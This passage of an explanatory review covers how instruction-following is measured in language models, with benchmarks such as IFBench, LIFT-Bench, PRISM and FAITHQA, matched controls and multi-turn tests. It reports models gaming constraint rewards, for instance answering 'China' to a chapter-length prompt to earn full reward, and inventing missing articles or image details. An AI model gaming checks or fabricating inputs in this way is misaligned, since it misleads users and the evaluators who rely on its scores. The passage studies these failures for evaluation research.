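| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The paper's introduction gives TÜLU's final IFBench score as 45.9, but its tables give 44.6. Practice carried over to IFBench, although all three models still failed more than half of it.

After the training, TÜLU's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, a user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and also requires at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted sections. The trained model outputs a long string of the keywords in bold type and doesn't attempt the mathematics. When Pyatkin and colleagues also rewarded general quality, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30.0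 and lost about three quarters of its earlier gain.

### Constraints on part of a document

IFEval and IFBench apply each constraint to the whole response and leave the task itself out of the score. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, changed both in LIFT-Bench, a set of 784 document-writing tasks released in October 2026. Most tasks come with an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. In one task, the model has to write about the Ice Hockey World Championships. The section on history must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, trace the event's origins and discuss its importance to the sport. A program checks the first two requirements and a judge model checks the other two. For tasks with an outline,

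score = 0.1 × (share of outline requirements met) + 0.9 × (share of all other constraints met)

Goldstein and colleagues' formula can give a perfectly formatted but meaningless response a higher score than the near-zero one they describe, because the 90% portion includes language, keywords and letter case as well as content. For example, a meaningless German sentence containing "tournament" three times would satisfy two of the four constraints on the history section.

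The judge model is also lenient. Goldstein and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 305 constraint-response pairs. The judge passed 45 of the 78 responses that the annotators had rejected. When they gave it the whole document instead of the relevant passage, it passed 68 of the 78.

They tested 17 models, running each task eight times. The table shows average scores for seven of them as of October 2026. The right-hand column gives scores for tasks with no outline, where every constraint applies to the whole document, as in IFEval.

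| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strongest models do worse on the whole-document tasks, although those tasks contain far fewer constraints. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, every model but one still scored significantly lower on the whole-document tasks. Some of this drop may come from conflicts between a task's constraints, which the researchers did not check for. For example, an instruction to write in capitals is harmless in a section of prose but could ruin a code sample if it applies to the whole document.

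Tying constraints to sections also shows whether adding constraints to one section lowers a model's score on another. Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of constraints on a section fixed and added more to other sections. GPT-5 nano's score on the unchanged sections fell by about 5.5% with each step up in difficulty, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3.

They also repeated the earlier training experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, using the 29 training constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues. The model's IFBench score rose from 27% to 43%, while its median response shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and to 18 with further training. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–1912 revolution in which no word appears more than four times. The model answered "China" and received the full reward. When the researchers trained the same model on their own tasks,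 its median response never fell below 389 words. On two outside benchmarks that use judges, training on the 29 constraints lowered scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points, and training on the researchers' tasks raised them by 0.9 and 0.3. These differences are too small to show that either kind of training changes how well a model follows instructions in general.

### What PRISM measures

A failed check shows that an output broke a constraint, but not why. The model may have ignored the constraint or been unable to do what the user asked. Wu and colleagues tried to separate these causes in PRISM, the April 2026 benchmark whose model rankings appeared in the previous section, by dividing its items according to the type of failure they expected. The benchmark has 1,933 items for false or outdated knowledge, 2,078 for missing knowledge, 2,995 for faulty reasoning and 2,442 for instruction errors. They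 define an instruction error as one in which the model has the necessary knowledge and reasoning ability but its output breaks an explicit constraint.

The instruction items fall into four groups:

- Format items require a particular structure, such as valid JSON (a standard format for data).
- Length items set a minimum, a maximum or an approximate number of words.
- Language items require an answer in German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Russian or Chinese.
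- The last group covers combined and more demanding constraints. It includes forbidden words, mixtures of length and format rules, and 300 mathematics problems.

Wu and colleagues began with 33,334 candidate items across all four failure types. Language-model agents put them into a common form, looked for supporting evidence, assigned each one a failure type and scored its quality. Eighty human reviewers then reduced the remaining 14,582 items to the final set.

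GPT-4o failed on 16.8% of instruction items, GPT-5.2 on 15.4% and Gemini 3 Pro on 10.9%. These figures are averages over 18 subsets, weighted equally regardless of size. If every item counted equally, GPT-5.2's rate would be about 20% and Gemini 3 Pro's about 13%. Gemini's lead comes largely from items that require an approximate length, where it passed 96.5% and GPT-5.2 only 56%. GPT-5.2 did better on data formats, passing 87% of items compared with Gemini's 66%.

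The results on the subset of 157 items about text structure look suspicious, because all 24 models scored between 29% and 48%. The small Llama 3 8B passed 29% of the items, Gemini 3 Pro 34% and GPT-5.2 37%, and models this different should not score so similarly. Faulty answer keys or checking code seem the most likely explanation, though the items could instead be unusually hard for every model.

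Wu and colleagues also examined whether training a model to reason makes it follow instructions less well. They fine-tuned (further trained) an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Its instruction error rate rose from 35.3% to 61.9%, but its error rate also rose on false knowledge, from 43.2% to 67.0%, and on missing knowledge, from 12.0% to 29.6%. Only its mathematics improved, with errors falling from 95.0% to 89.1%. This looks more like general damage, or a change in how the model lays out its answers, than a specific trade-off between reasoning and following instructions.

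*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison because it tests the same models with their built-in reasoning switched on and off. Across five sizes of Qwen3, reasoning consistently lowered the pass rate on two IFEval constraints, writing entirely in lowercase and avoiding commas. On word-count constraints, it either had little effect or improved results. The effect of reasoning seems to depend on the constraint, which a single error rate for all instructions would not show.

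### Does PRISM isolate the cause?

Wu and colleagues' definition requires adequate knowledge and skill, but their procedure never checks whether a given model has the knowledge and skill an item requires. The agent that assigned the failure types saw the question and its reference answer, and picked the mistake a model was most likely to make. The human reviewers had to assume that the model already had any knowledge an item required. The procedure therefore fixed each item's failure type before any of the 24 models had answered.

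Llama 3 8B passed 96% of the items that require German but only 47% of those that require Japanese. It may have ignored the instruction more often when asked for Japanese, or it may just write Japanese badly. By the benchmark's own definition, a failure caused by poor Japanese is not an instruction error. Similarly, if passing the 300 mathematics problems depends on the right result, a model that follows every format rule but miscalculates counts as having disobeyed.

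An output can also pass the checks and still be false. The prompt for combined constraints includes a sample task: multiply 8 by 9 and give the result in capital letters, without digits and without the letter E. The sample answer, "SIXTY-TWO", obeys all three rules but is wrong. The correct answer, "SEVENTY-TWO", breaks the rules because it contains an E.

In another published item, the model must explain why 32 grams of almonds contain 396 calories, without using commas. The calorie figure is false, since even 32 grams of pure fat contain fewer than 300 calories. A model could therefore invent an explanation for it and still satisfy the only constraint.

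PRISM's instruction error rate is a usable measure of how often outputs break the stated rules, but it does not show how often a model broke rules it could have followed.

### Matched control prompts

A tester can get closer to that second figure by giving the model each task twice, once with the constraint and once without it. The version without the constraint is a matched control. It shows whether the model can do the underlying task, and the tester then counts failures only among the items it can do:

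matched failure rate = (items passed without the constraint but failed with it) ÷ (items passed without the constraint)

Suppose a test has 200 arithmetic problems, each with the constraint "write all numbers as words". Without the constraint, the model solves 160 of them. With the constraint, it uses digits in 44 responses, including 24 on problems it had solved without it. The ordinary failure rate is 44 ÷ 200, or 22%, while the matched rate, which counts only the problems it had solved, is 24 ÷ 160, or 15%. The other 20 failures were on problems it had not solved, and may have had more to do with the arithmetic than with the instruction.

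The tester should record two verdicts for each constrained response, one for the constraint and one for the task. Otherwise a wrong sum in correctly spelled words would look the same as a right sum in digits. The model may also pass the control once by luck, so it is safer to run the control several times and keep only the items that the model nearly always gets right.

This control tests whether the model can do the task, but not whether it has the skill that the constraint requires. For the Japanese items, the tester would also need an easy request, such as two sentences in Japanese about the weather. A model that also fails this request probably does not know Japanese.

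Farajidizaji and Raina's failure rate, described in the first section, uses the same kind of denominator. *KCIF* (Murthy and Contractor, 2024) made a related comparison on a larger scale by adding simple instructions to existing multiple-choice questions, such as changing the case of the answer or sorting the options. Performance fell by 40% to 50% for large and frontier models, and by more than 80% for some smaller ones. It also fell when the added instruction should have changed nothing, such as changing the case of an answer that is a number. Some of the drop from a real constraint may therefore come merely from having an extra instruction in the prompt. A third version of each prompt, with an irrelevant instruction added, would measure that part.

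A control can also show when a response passed for reasons unrelated to the instruction. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of "less than 487 words". The sample response is about a dozen words long, and the model would almost certainly have stayed under the limit without the instruction.

The length items in PRISM show how much this can distort a score. Llama 3 8B met 100% of the maximum lengths but only 23% of the minimum ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 70% of the maximums and 100% of the minimums. This is probably because Llama tends to write briefly and Claude at length. To check, the tester can run the constraint's function on the control output. If that output already passes, the item is little use for measuring whether the model follows the instruction.

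*The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tests models on multiple-choice questions with an instruction to reply with only a letter, a number or a Roman numeral, then on the same prompts without the instruction. The difference in how often the model uses the right format measures the instruction's effect.

Some constraints can't have a control of this kind. If a user asks the model to translate a sentence into Spanish, removing the instruction leaves no task. A tester can still check separately whether the model can translate that sentence, for example by wording the request in several plain ways, and exclude the items on which it never succeeds.

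## Detecting requirements that a model drops or invents

A program can count the words in an answer, but it can't easily decide whether a questionnaire suits hotel guests or whether every explorer on a list was Spanish. To check requirements like the last two, testers usually split the request into short questions and have a person or a judge model answer each one.

*InFoBench* (2024) is an early benchmark of this kind. It turns the request "Make a questionnaire to help hotel guests write hotel reviews" into three yes-or-no questions: whether the text is a questionnaire, whether it is meant for hotel guests, and whether it would help them write reviews. The benchmark has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. Its score is

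share of requirements met = ("yes" answers across all instructions) ÷ (questions across all instructions)

The formula pools all the questions, so an instruction with ten requirements counts five times as much as one with two. It also gives every question the same weight, so a model that writes an essay instead of a questionnaire may lose no more points than it would for a minor flaw. *TOWER* (2024) reuses these instructions and questions and proposes giving the more important questions more weight.

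### The FAITHQA benchmark

Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, applied the same approach to hallucination. They call output an "intent hallucination" if it drops part of a request (omission) or responds to something the request doesn't contain (misinterpretation). Formally, a query q has a set of constraints C(q), and a faulty response suits a different set, Ĉ(q), in which a constraint is missing or altered. If a user asks for three Spanish explorers and gets three Portuguese ones, the response suits the request "name three explorers", which lacks the nationality constraint.

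Their benchmark, FAITHQA, has 20,068 queries. About three quarters of them test misinterpretation.

| Failure tested | Task | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | List things that meet several conditions | 3,000 |
| Omission | Write a story or poem under several constraints | 2,000 |
| Misinterpretation | Judge how well a response answers a query, using an article | 3,210 |
| Misinterpretation | Explain how three articles relate to each other | 5,929 |
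| Misinterpretation | Summarize and compare three articles | 5,929 |

The omission tasks combine multiple constraints. For one factual question, the model must name three European explorers who sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. For the stories and poems, Hao and colleagues wrote 40 constraints by hand and had a language model combine random selections of them. Queries with up to four constraints count as easy and the rest as hard.

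The misinterpretation tasks use 200 news reports on culture, health, history and technology. Each prompt needs three inputs but includes only two. A model passes only if it detects the missing input and then asks for it or declines the task. In one published failure, GPT-4o received an article and a response but no query. It praised the response for summarizing the article well, which was not the task. In another, the third of three articles was missing, and GPT-4o invented one that supported the first.

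Some of the omission items are flawed. A sample poem task requires lines of exactly seven words, "with each word ending with a different vowel (A, E, I, O, U)". Read literally, the task is impossible, because there are only five vowels for seven words. Hao and colleagues attribute many failures on word and letter counts to the way models split text into tokens. That would make them failures of skill, but the benchmark still counts them as intent hallucination. A matched control prompt, described in the previous section, would help separate the two.

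### The Constraint Score

To grade responses, Hao and colleagues use GPT-4o as a judge model. The procedure has four steps:

1. The judge checks that the query comes with everything it needs, then splits it into short constraints.
2. It sorts the constraints into three groups. Locations, times, subjects and actions are mandatory. Qualifiers and quantities are important. Anything else, including exclusions, is optional.
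3. It decides, yes or no, whether the response satisfies each constraint.
4. It adds up the weights of the satisfied constraints, divides by the total weight and multiplies by ten.

Constraint Score = 10 × (weight of satisfied constraints) ÷ (weight of all constraints)

Hao and colleagues give mandatory constraints a weight of 3, important ones 2 and optional ones 1. Suppose a user writes, "List three Spanish explorers," and the model names Vasco da Gama, Bartolomeu Dias and Pedro Álvares Cabral, who were all Portuguese.

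| Constraint | Group | Weight | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a list | Mandatory | 3 | Yes |
| Name explorers | Mandatory | 3 | Yes |
| Name three of them | Important | 2 | Yes |
| Name only Spanish ones | Important | 2 | No |

The satisfied constraints weigh 8 out of 10, so the response scores 8, although the user can't use any of the three names. The average gives credit for each constraint separately, but three explorers are no use to somebody who needs Spanish ones. Strict accuracy, which gives no partial credit, would score this response zero, and so would a gate that requires the correct nationality.

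The score also depends on how the judge sorts the constraints. If the judge treats "Spanish" as a location instead of a qualifier, it becomes mandatory and the score falls to 7.3. Breaking an exclusion lowers the score least, because exclusions carry the lowest weight. For the question about explorers not born in England or Portugal, the judge might extract four mandatory constraints, one important constraint, and the exclusion as an optional one. A response that breaks only the exclusion would then score 9.3. Hao and colleagues describe scores of 9 or more as strong adherence, yet their own example illustrates this failure.

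The score also doesn't reflect constraints that the judge failed to extract. If the judge leaves "Spanish" off the list in step 1, the answer about Portuguese explorers scores 10.

A tester could instead compare the output with an answer written by a person, but people leave things out too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of omissions in AI-written medical notes, also found omissions in the reference notes that clinicians wrote for public collections of consultations. In one collection, missing facts made up 574 of the 1,030 discrepancies. The researchers therefore built their own test notes, each with a known omission.

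### Results on models from 2023 and 2024

Hao and colleagues tested seven non-reasoning models. To save money, they used a random sample of 150 questions for each category and difficulty level. With a sample of that size, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The table gives the share of perfect responses (those with a Constraint Score of 10) for four of the models.

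| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 49% | 57% | 37% | 20% |
| Stories | 38% | 29% | 34% | 8% |
| Poems | 40% | 51% | 60% | 7% |
| Judging a response, one input missing | 9% | 7% | 29% | 23% |
| Relating three articles, one missing | 12% | 7% | 15% | 22% |
| Summarizing three articles, one missing | 6% | 4% | 9% | 11% |

These models are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show that a model can have a higher average score on a task it fails more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average Constraint Score was 6.73 on the factual questions, where 37% of its responses were perfect, and 7.87 on the summaries with a missing article, where only 9% were.

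In the paper's summary table, Mistral 7B, the weakest model on the omission tasks, beats GPT-4o on all three tasks with a missing input, but this may be an error. A more detailed table breaks results down by whether the query, the response or the article was missing. Those columns fit the task of judging a response, although the caption names a different task. GPT-4o's success rate averages about 25% in the detailed table but is 9% in the summary table, while Mistral's averages about 2% in the detailed table but is 23% in the summary. The rankings on the missing-input tasks are therefore hard to trust, though success rates are low in both tables.

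The detailed table also suggests that results depend heavily on which input is removed. GPT-4o handled a missing response correctly 45% of the time, a missing article 20% and a missing query only 10%. All three figures are multiples of one twentieth, so each probably comes from just 20 responses, but the gap between 45% and 10% is large. GPT-4o may have done worst on missing queries because a model can guess the query from the response, as GPT-4o in effect did when it praised the summary.

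Hao and colleagues' results on factual questions only partly support their conclusion that the share of perfect responses consistently falls as constraints increase. In five of the 21 combinations of model and topic, the share was higher on hard questions than on easy ones. For Llama 3 70B, it rose from 48% to 66% on culture. The researchers also gave well-known subjects few constraints and obscure subjects many, so a lower score on a hard question may be due to the subject's obscurity rather than the number of constraints.

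To check the Constraint Score, the researchers had people grade 1,000 responses to the omission tasks. They compared the human scores with the Constraint Score and with those of a plain judge, which rated how well each response addressed the query on a scale of 1 to 10. The mean squared error was 0.50 for the Constraint Score and 4.72 for the plain judge, which corresponds to typical errors of about 0.7 and 2.2 points.

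This large improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human graders also split each query into constraints and calculated the Constraint Score themselves. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4o applies the formula much as people do, but it doesn't show that the formula measures what users care about. A person following the formula would also give the Portuguese explorers example an 8. The comparison also left out the misinterpretation tasks, which make up most of the benchmark.

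### Do factual checks catch these failures?

An ordinary factuality test may catch a response that drops a constraint if the response also contains a factual error. Hao and colleagues therefore measured what share of the faulty answers to factual questions were factually accurate. On easy culture questions, the share was 54.9% for GPT-4o and 81.7% for GPT-4o-mini.

By their own definition, the numbers show that factual checks catch a larger share of faulty answers from larger models, which contradicts their conclusion that the checks become less effective. If 54.9% of GPT-4o's faulty answers were accurate, a factual check would flag the other 45.1%, compared with 18.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The same holds for all six combinations of topic and difficulty. It also holds for the two Llama models, where an average of 79% of the larger model's faulty answers were accurate, compared with 90% of the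 smaller model's.

The authors may have defined the column backwards. If it gives the share of faulty answers that contain errors, their conclusion follows. But the text and the table's caption give the same definition, so a reader can't tell whether the definition or the conclusion is wrong. Either way, a factual check would miss about half of GPT-4o's faulty answers on easy culture questions.

The factual check also mixes the two kinds of failure it is supposed to separate, because GPT-4o judges both whether the response contains inaccuracies and whether it "neglects any factual information that is required by the query". A response could therefore fail the check for an omission.

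The paper's lead example has a similar problem. Asked for Spanish explorers who had circumnavigated the globe, GPT-4o named Ferdinand Magellan, adding that he was born in Portugal but sailed under the Spanish flag. Hao and colleagues present this as a factually accurate answer that ignores the word "Spain". But Magellan died in the Philippines in 1521, before his expedition completed the voyage, and Juan Sebastián Elcano brought the surviving ship home, so the answer is also factually doubtful. The scoring prompt gives the judge the query, the constraints and the response but no answer key, so the judge can miss this kind of error too.

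In a less famous but better example from the same paper, a user asks for two festivals that are celebrated only in England and date from before the Norman Conquest. GPT-4o offers Midsummer and mentions that it is widely celebrated in Scandinavia and the Baltic states. The remark is true, and it shows that the answer violates the requirement that the festival be celebrated only in England.

Both responses mention that they do not match the request. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that models often "know" they are omitting something, and suggest that training models to explain their reasoning may be the cause. A simpler conclusion is that the constraint influenced the text without determining the answer. "Omission" is a slightly misleading term, since the responses address the constraint but fail to satisfy it.

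### Missing inputs in later models

Hao and colleagues found that models scored low on missing inputs. Whether newer models do better depends heavily on the test.

In a test reported in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI removed every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. But according to GPT-5's system card, OpenAI had trained the model on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them, so its good score, as with IFEval, may partly reflect practice on similar items. On AbstentionBench, which covers unanswerable questions more broadly, GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, only slightly more than o3's 44%.

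*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on a different set of image questions. Its benchmark, Phantom-0, covers 20 categories, including medicine and science, and supplies no images. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions commonly used in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The two studies used different questions and counted failures differently, so their results don't contradict each other, but the 9% figure can't be applied to missing images in general.

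Asadi and colleagues also show that correct answers aren't good evidence that nothing was missing. Across six benchmarks of images and video, four frontier models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the researchers withheld the visual input. The models could often infer the answer from the question's wording and general knowledge. When the researchers told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell. The test therefore has to withhold input without telling the model, and score whether the response points out that it is missing.

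When Gemini 3 Pro was asked 200 times to diagnose a patient from a scan or photograph that didn't exist, it reported diseases more often than it gave a normal result or no diagnosis. Its frequent answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested models on medical questions that lacked details needed for a safe answer. When the case seemed low-risk, models gave a definitive answer 73% to 96% of the time, averaging 81%. When it seemed urgent, the average was 19%. A test of only urgent cases would have made these models look far more careful than they are with everyday questions.

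How well models detect a gap also depends on its type. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) introduces a set of 274 mathematical, logical and everyday word problems with missing or conflicting premises, made by altering sound problems in six ways. Several models did fairly well when the missing premise was a number, but altered qualifiers were difficult, and no model did well on all six types. A missing number is probably easier to detect because the calculation can't go ahead without it.

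Developers now run tests of this kind before release. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, the company tested Claude Mythos Preview on 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders, and on another 500 that required tools the model didn't have. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or invent inputs. Anthropic compared the model with its own earlier models on its own audit, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on FAITHQA or Phantom-0.

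### Scoring a response to a gap

Missing information is harder to detect than ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that the wording of an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, but often nothing in a request shows that a detail is missing. A model can assume a value for that detail and produce a fluent answer that never mentions the assumption.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify removed text. Models performed poorly, but they improved substantially when placeholders marked the gaps. Removing fewer pieces made the task harder. Testers should therefore report results for prompts with an empty "Article 3" heading separately from results for prompts that omit the third article entirely.

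Tests also differ in which responses pass. Suppose a model says that the third article is missing, writes a hypothetical one and completes the analysis. Hao and colleagues count this as a failure because the user wanted the real article. By Asadi and colleagues' definition, a response is not a mirage if it says that its image is hypothetical. The scoring in *Ask, Condition or Abstain* recognizes conditional answers as well as asking and abstaining.

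Whether a model should fill in missing information depends on the request. An analysis of an invented article is useless, but a travel budget that states its assumed exchange rate may be what the user needs. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as filling routine gaps from context and asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. A test that accepted only refusals would penalize that behavior even where it helps.

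It is therefore useful to record separately whether the response mentions the gap and what it does next. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) offers a measure for this:

abstention after detection = (responses that mention the gap and abstain) ÷ (responses that mention the gap)

If a model mentions a missing article in 60 of 100 responses and declines to continue in 45 of those, the rate is 45/60, or 75%. The 15 responses that mention the gap and continue anyway need a different remedy from the 40 that never mention it.

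A model that always asks for more information would get a perfect score on a test that contains only incomplete prompts. Adding the complete version of each prompt helps, but not enough. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) criticizes a medical benchmark built by removing more and more information from complete cases. In such a benchmark, the prompts with less information are also the ones that can't be answered, so a model could do well by responding to the amount of information rather than to whether it is sufficient.

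A test that removes necessary information from a prompt should include a second version that removes something unimportant instead. Suppose a user supplies the nightly prices and breakfast hours of two hotels and asks which is cheaper for three nights. The model should point out the missing price if the tester removes one, but answer the question if the tester removes only the breakfast hours. Requiring the correct response to both versions prevents a model from passing just by reporting missing information whenever the prompt is shorter.

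## Testing whether instructions still hold many turns later

Most of the tests described so far put every requirement in the message that the model answers. In a long conversation, a user may mention a requirement once in passing and later change it, cancel it or make it depend on something that hasn't happened yet. A tester therefore has to record which instructions are in force at the final turn and judge the response against them.

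Suppose a user is planning a pottery class and mentions prices in five of 20 messages.

| Turn | User's message | Full price in force | Member price in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A place costs $40. Members always pay half. | $40 | $20 |
| 6 | Make it $30. | $30 | $15 |
| 11 | Actually, go back to the original price. | $40 | $20 |
| 15 | Would $50 be too much? Probably. Leave it as it is. | $40 | $20 |
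| 20 | Write the poster, with both prices. | $40 | $20 |

The correct poster gives $40 and $20. A poster with $30 uses a price the user has replaced, and one with $50 uses a price the user considered and rejected. A poster with $40 and $15 has the right full price but a member price left over from the cheaper version.

A model could also write $40 and $20 by ignoring everything between the first message and the last. To catch this, the tester can add a second version without turn 11, where the correct prices are $30 and $15. A model that always uses the first price passes only the original version, and a model that always uses the last price mentioned fails both.

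### Conversations of three turns and of fifty

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended IFEval's prompts to three turns and translated them into seven more languages, which produced 4,501 conversations. All 14 models tested did worse with each turn. The average accuracy of the best one, OpenAI's o1-preview, fell from 87.7% on the first turn to 70.7% on the third.

The later turns also add constraints, so that fall doesn't show that o1-preview forgot anything. If a model satisfies each of three constraints 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will satisfy all three in only 73% of its responses, even if it forgets nothing. Three turns are also no longer much of a challenge. On a similar test in Brazilian Portuguese, *CAPITU* (2026), GPT-5-mini got all three turns right in 96% of conversations and Gemini 3 Pro in 95%.

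*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of the number of constraints separately from the effect of conversation length. One part of the benchmark has 1,245 tasks of 4 to 10 turns, with one to three constraints that a program can check. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every constraint in 48.4% of these tasks. For most models, the pass rate with three constraints was only about a third of the rate with one. But conversation length had no detectable effect, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones.

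This is good evidence that such short tests measure the difficulty of combining constraints more than they measure memory. The result may slightly understate forgetting, because the researchers kept a task only if a strong model satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. That filter would remove any conversation in which the strong model reliably forgot something.

Over longer conversations, models do seem to follow older instructions less reliably. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 models, most of them open-weight, through 50-turn conversations and checked every response against the constraints then in force. When the user gave one constraint in the first message and never changed it, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns. It fell by 38% when the user gave three constraints at the start, and by 63% when the user added them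 one at a time, though part of the 63% drop arises because those conversations start with one constraint and end with three.

In another version, the user replaced the constraint every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its starting level after each replacement and then fell again, often faster than before. The decline seems to depend on how much text has accumulated since the user stated the constraint. Conversation length alone can't explain it, because models could follow a new constraint at turn 41 about as well as at turn 1.

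A test with a fixed number of turns also becomes too easy as models improve. In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead let each conversation run until the model fails three turns in a row. (The paper's formula for this rule has its two cases swapped and would end a conversation after three successes.) Their benchmark, EvolIF, has 150 conversations in which the user adds, changes and removes constraints, moves to new topics and returns to old ones. To avoid impossible combinations, they sorted the constraints into 12 groups of mutually exclusive options and allowed each topic at most one active constraint from each group at a time.

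GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and got 14.1 of them fully right. Its "robustness", the average share of fully correct turns per conversation, was 66.4%, compared with 60.8% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Its recovery rate, the share of failed turns followed by a correct one, was only 29%.

The stopping rule lowers both percentages. Because each conversation ends with three failures in a row, a model that lasts six turns can't get more than half of them right. A model that recovered from its only earlier failure would still have a recovery rate of one in three, because the first two of the final failures are each followed by another. The turn counts also depend on the rule. When Jia and colleagues ended conversations at the first failure, GPT-5's total with partial credit fell from 17.1 turns to 7.0.

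### Requests that arrive in pieces or change

Users often spread a request over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits 600 requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user later adds that Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that two melt every 15 minutes. The user never revises anything, so the model only has to put the pieces together.

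The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task and ran each request ten times. On average, scores were 39% lower when a request was split across several messages than when the model received it all in one. (The paper also describes a fall from 90% to 65%, a relative drop of only 28%, but its results table supports the 39%.) When the researchers sent all the pieces together as a list, models kept about 95% of their original score, so splitting the requests lost little information.

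Most of the drop came from greater variation between runs. The models' best-run scores fell by 16% on average, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled.

A further experiment shows that forgetting was only part of the problem. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the whole request in one message and 59.1 with the request split across several messages. When the user added a last message that repeated every piece, the score rose to 76.6. That message contained the complete request, so forgetting can't explain the remaining gap of 16 points. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own earlier attempts. The same repetition would be an easy control to add to any test of long conversations, because a model that still fails after the user repeats all the instructions hasn't simply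 forgotten them.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) extends this work to requests that change during a conversation. The researchers built each conversation backward from an existing problem. It may begin with a related task or different details, but it arrives at the original problem within seven turns, so the original answer key still applies. GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% of the mathematics problems when it received them in one message and 80.5% at the end of such a conversation.

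Some other drops have less to do with tracking changes. On software tasks, GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero, and the researchers report that it easily reached its limit of 100 tool calls per turn.

In these conversations the latest value is always the right one, so a model could handle every revision by taking the newest number. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by using proposals that the user accepts in one version and rejects in another. In the paper's example, a user finds that four bags cost $300 and suggests buying two instead. The answer should change to $150 only if the user accepts the suggestion.

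| Version of the conversation | Average accuracy, eight models |
|---|---|
| No proposed change | 55.4% |
| Two clarifying questions, no proposed change | 51.0% |
| Proposed change, accepted | 49.9% |
| Proposed change, rejected | 47.4% |

Scores fell by eight points when the user proposed a change and then rejected it, although the task stayed the same. The clarifying questions lowered scores by 4.4 points, so about half of the loss may come from the extra conversation and the rest from the proposal itself. On tasks that a model got right with no proposal but wrong after a rejected one, about 60% of the wrong answers contained the rejected content, which supports this explanation.

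Repetition makes this worse. In a follow-up with four models, four rejected proposals lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 points for four rounds of clarification. Even when Chen and colleagues put the request, the proposal and the rejection into a single message, accuracy was 7.5 points lower than with the request alone.

### The six failure types in Hy-MultiTurn

The most detailed test of long conversations is *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao et al., 2026), a Chinese benchmark from Tencent and Peking University. Ye, Tao and colleagues reviewed failed conversations from a large chatbot, identified six recurring types of failure, and wrote 209 new tasks. Each task has 12 to 76 turns, many of them unrelated small talk, and its last message tests for one type of failure. MultiChallenge, an earlier benchmark, tests some of the same abilities in shorter conversations.

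| Failure type | Earlier in the conversation | Final message | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting a passing remark | The user mentions cat hair on the couch | Asks for ten flowers for the home | Lists lilies, which are toxic to cats |
| Missing part of an edit | The user sets dozens of rules for a recipe, then swaps an ingredient | Asks for the final recipe | Changes one place and misses the others |
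| Using an outdated value | The user revises prices and discounts several times | Asks for the final prices | Gives a price that the user has replaced |
| Picking the wrong object | The user describes ten plants | Asks for care notes on plants that meet several conditions | Includes a plant that the conditions exclude |
| Acting too early | The user lists the events that justify quarantining a batch of medicine, and none occurs | Asks for quarantine actions by batch | Writes the actions anyway |
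| Misreading a distant reference | The user sets a rule for refund tickets, then discusses another kind of ticket | "Does it still go that way?" | Answers about the other kind |

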